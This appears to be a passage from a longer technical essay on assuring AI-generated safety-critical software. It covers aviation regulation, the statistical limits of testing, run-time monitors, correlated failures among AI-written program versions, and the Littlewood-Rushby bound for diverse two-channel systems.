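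The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI rules in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and assist or work with people, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA left generative AI for later. The agency also wanted to allow "controlled experimentation" where the risk is lower, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In mid-2026, it invited comments on a broader concept paper that includes operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026).

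EASA is working separately on AI-based tools, in a phase that Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* dates from 2024 to 2027. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a September 2026 paper for a conference of civil-aviation directors, is the clearest statement so far. EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need qualification if its outputs are fully and independently verified, and that otherwise the company should qualify the tool according to the risk.

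Many of the loops described so far would fail a requirement for full, independent verification, because they either prove only that the code will not crash or rely on tests written by the model that wrote the code.

Other standards bodies are at an earlier stage. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety, lists the draft standard ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard on AI that was planned for publication at the end of 2026.

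### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

The most critical aircraft functions must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains how this limit is derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, and none of them should occur in the life of the fleet, the rate of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

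Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program with exactly that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(−T/10⁹) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

That is about 342,000 years, based on the failure model in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). For a target ten times stricter, they found that 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

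Finding and repairing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data on how fast six programs had improved as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the improvement would continue at the same pace. At that pace, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The same calculation applies to a loop that tests and repairs code.

Faster computers weaken this argument. If a control program needs a tenth of a millisecond of processor time for each tenth of a second of flight, 10,000 processors can simulate three billion hours in under two weeks. But the result is valid only if the simulator produces inputs as often as they occur in real flight, including conditions that arise once in a hundred million hours, and if something judges every output correctly. Nobody has enough flight data to confirm that a simulator is this accurate.

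Testing works better for functions that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, only 16 days of testing are needed to show that it meets the same target. To be 95% confident that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, testers need to run about 3,000 realistic demands without a failure.

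The standards reflect these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a passage from DO-178C that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because no available method gave trustworthy results. The paper also notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top level but says that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

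### Handing control to a simpler program

The backup controller that Zheng and colleagues add to vehicles and robots is an example of run-time assurance, a way to use a program that nobody can prove correct or test well enough. Their design follows the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of this approach. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes the same arrangement.

Only the monitor, the switch and the backup then need the most demanding evidence. An AI agent could rewrite the complex program often without anyone having to produce that evidence again, as with the generated device drivers and their mediator.

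The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose a car travels at speed v, the monitor and the switch together take t seconds, and the backup brakes at a deceleration of a. The monitor must hand over while the distance to an obstacle is still at least

v × t + v² / 2a.

At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.2 seconds and a = 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 37 metres. If the camera takes an extra second to detect a pedestrian, the car needs 57 metres. A monitor whose only rule was "no collisions" would report the violation correctly, but only after the collision had happened.

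A car's backup program can usually stop the car, but an aircraft's backup has to keep the aircraft flying until someone can land it. That program is much harder to write and verify. An infusion pump that delivers a vital drug has a similar problem.

A poor main program also makes the system rely on the backup more often. If the backup fails once in 10,000 handovers and the monitor hands over every 1,000 hours, the system fails once in ten million hours. If a new version of the main program triggers a handover every ten hours, the system fails once in 100,000 hours, although the monitor and the backup are unchanged. With Simplex, the generated code therefore needs less evidence, but it still needs some. Zheng and colleagues use tests to find the main program's failure modes and to set the monitor's thresholds.

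### Do the layers multiply?

If tests and a monitor each miss one faulty program in 100, the share that gets past both is one in 10,000 only if the two checks miss faults independently of each other.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea on programs. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs.

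The programs were good, and six of them never failed. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

Students working separately had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made some of the same mistakes as others.

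*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
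| Expected number if failures were independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' most common mistake was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by computing the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

Changing the coding tool made only a small difference. Of the pairs of faulty programs from the same tool, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

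Ron and colleagues still recommend running three versions and taking a majority vote, which cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. A single very bad program accounts for more than half of the first figure, so the improvement is less impressive than it looks. The other 47 programs averaged 173. Voting works very well against an occasional bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three versions share. When a group of three did fail, it failed on 416 inputs on average, close to the maximum of 419.

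Models share errors on other tasks as well:

- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- On a legal exam, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.
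- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

These studies cover questions and forecasts, and a multiple-choice exam exaggerates agreement because it offers few wrong answers. But given their results and those of the coding experiment, it is unsafe to assume that a second model will catch what the first missed.

A company also cannot establish by testing that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of about three failures per ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

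### A bound that does multiply

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is justified. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its makers had to show that it fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults.

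Call the primary system A and the secondary one B. Let p be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and q the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that some demand exists on which it would fail. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both systems fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

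We can multiply p and q because they measure different kinds of thing. A may fail on one demand and succeed on the next, whereas B is either perfect or not. If we already know p, learning that B has a fault tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on a given demand. With two ordinary programs, one program's failure suggests that the demand is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. The bound also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

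This result suits a complex generated program with a small, proved monitor, but it has conditions:

- Either system must be able to make things safe without the other. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning* states this as the need for at least one guaranteed safe state.
- "Perfect" means that B never fails in a way that matters for safety. A valid proof is evidence of this, but isn't enough by itself, because the specification may be wrong.
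- The tests that establish p must use demands as they occur in practice, and a reliable way of judging the answers.
- Nothing may cause both systems to fail together.

The last condition is never entirely certain, so Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound roughly C + p × q. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit British nuclear regulators recommend. The bound in the example is then 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving p and q to 10⁻⁴ each would reduce their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore useful for a reactor's shutdown system, but as it stands it can't support a claim of 10⁻⁹ for an aircraft.

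In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby describe another variant, which doesn't assume that an assessor's doubts about A and B are independent. If the assessor is 95% sure that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that q is, the assessor can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, the product of the two bounds. The doubts add up, so each extra layer leaves the assessor less confident in the combined figure.

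An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a separate monitor. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel level and could give a warning, but the warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same mistaken idea of when a fuel computer counts as healthy. They conclude that a monitor should check the safety of the whole system, such as how much fuel is in each tank, instead of the detailed requirements of one component.

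A second system can also act when it shouldn't. A false alarm from B can shut down a healthy reactor or take a working function away from a pilot, and the bound on missed failures doesn't cover this risk.

### If one model writes everything

Suppose a hospital requires an infusion pump to deliver 5 micrograms of a drug per kilogram of body weight per minute, but a model omits "per kilogram". It writes code that gives every patient 5 micrograms a minute, a specification that requires this rate, and a monitor that enforces it. The proof succeeds, the tests derived from the specification pass, and the monitor raises no alarm, even though a patient who weighs 70 kilograms gets one-seventieth of the required dose.

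Such a mistake counts toward C in the bound. If the model misreads one requirement in 100 this way, C is 0.01, and the total is about 1,000 times the 10⁻⁵ that p and q alone would give.

Average figures for a model can hide the fact that its code and monitors fail together. Suppose a model misinterprets one task in 100. On those tasks, its code fails on 10% of demands and its monitor misses every failure, while on all other tasks both are perfect. On average, its code then fails on 0.1% of demands, and 1% of its monitors are faulty. Multiplying these gives an undetected failure probability of one in 100,000, but the true average is one in 1,000, the same as without monitors, because the code fails only on tasks where the monitor is also faulty.

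Testing the particular program solves this, provided that the expected answers don't come from the model that wrote it. A program that fails on 10% of demands has practically no chance of passing 3,000 realistic tests. If the program passes them all, its p is small, and the bound holds for it even if the same model wrote the monitor. But if the model also supplied the expected answers, they would contain the same misunderstanding, and the program would pass all 3,000 tests.

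So who writes the specification and the expected answers matters more than whether different models write the code and the monitor. For the pump, a pharmacist could calculate the right doses for a range of patients without consulting the model's specification. Comparing the pump's dose for the first patient with the pharmacist's would expose the mistake. OpenSSH, which other people had written, exposed a fault of this kind in the SSH software that Philipp's agents wrote.

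The value of q also needs evidence. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed system. Of the programs that VCG released as fully verified, 11% to 15% failed hidden tests. Those were contest problems, and a single-rule monitor should be easier to get right, but nobody has yet measured q for AI-written monitors.

If the final assessment finds a fault in B, Littlewood and Rushby require the makers to replace B entirely, because the fault disproves the claim that B was perfect. They accept repairs earlier in development. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a loop that sends the result of the final assessment back to the generator, accepts a small repair and runs the same assessment again.
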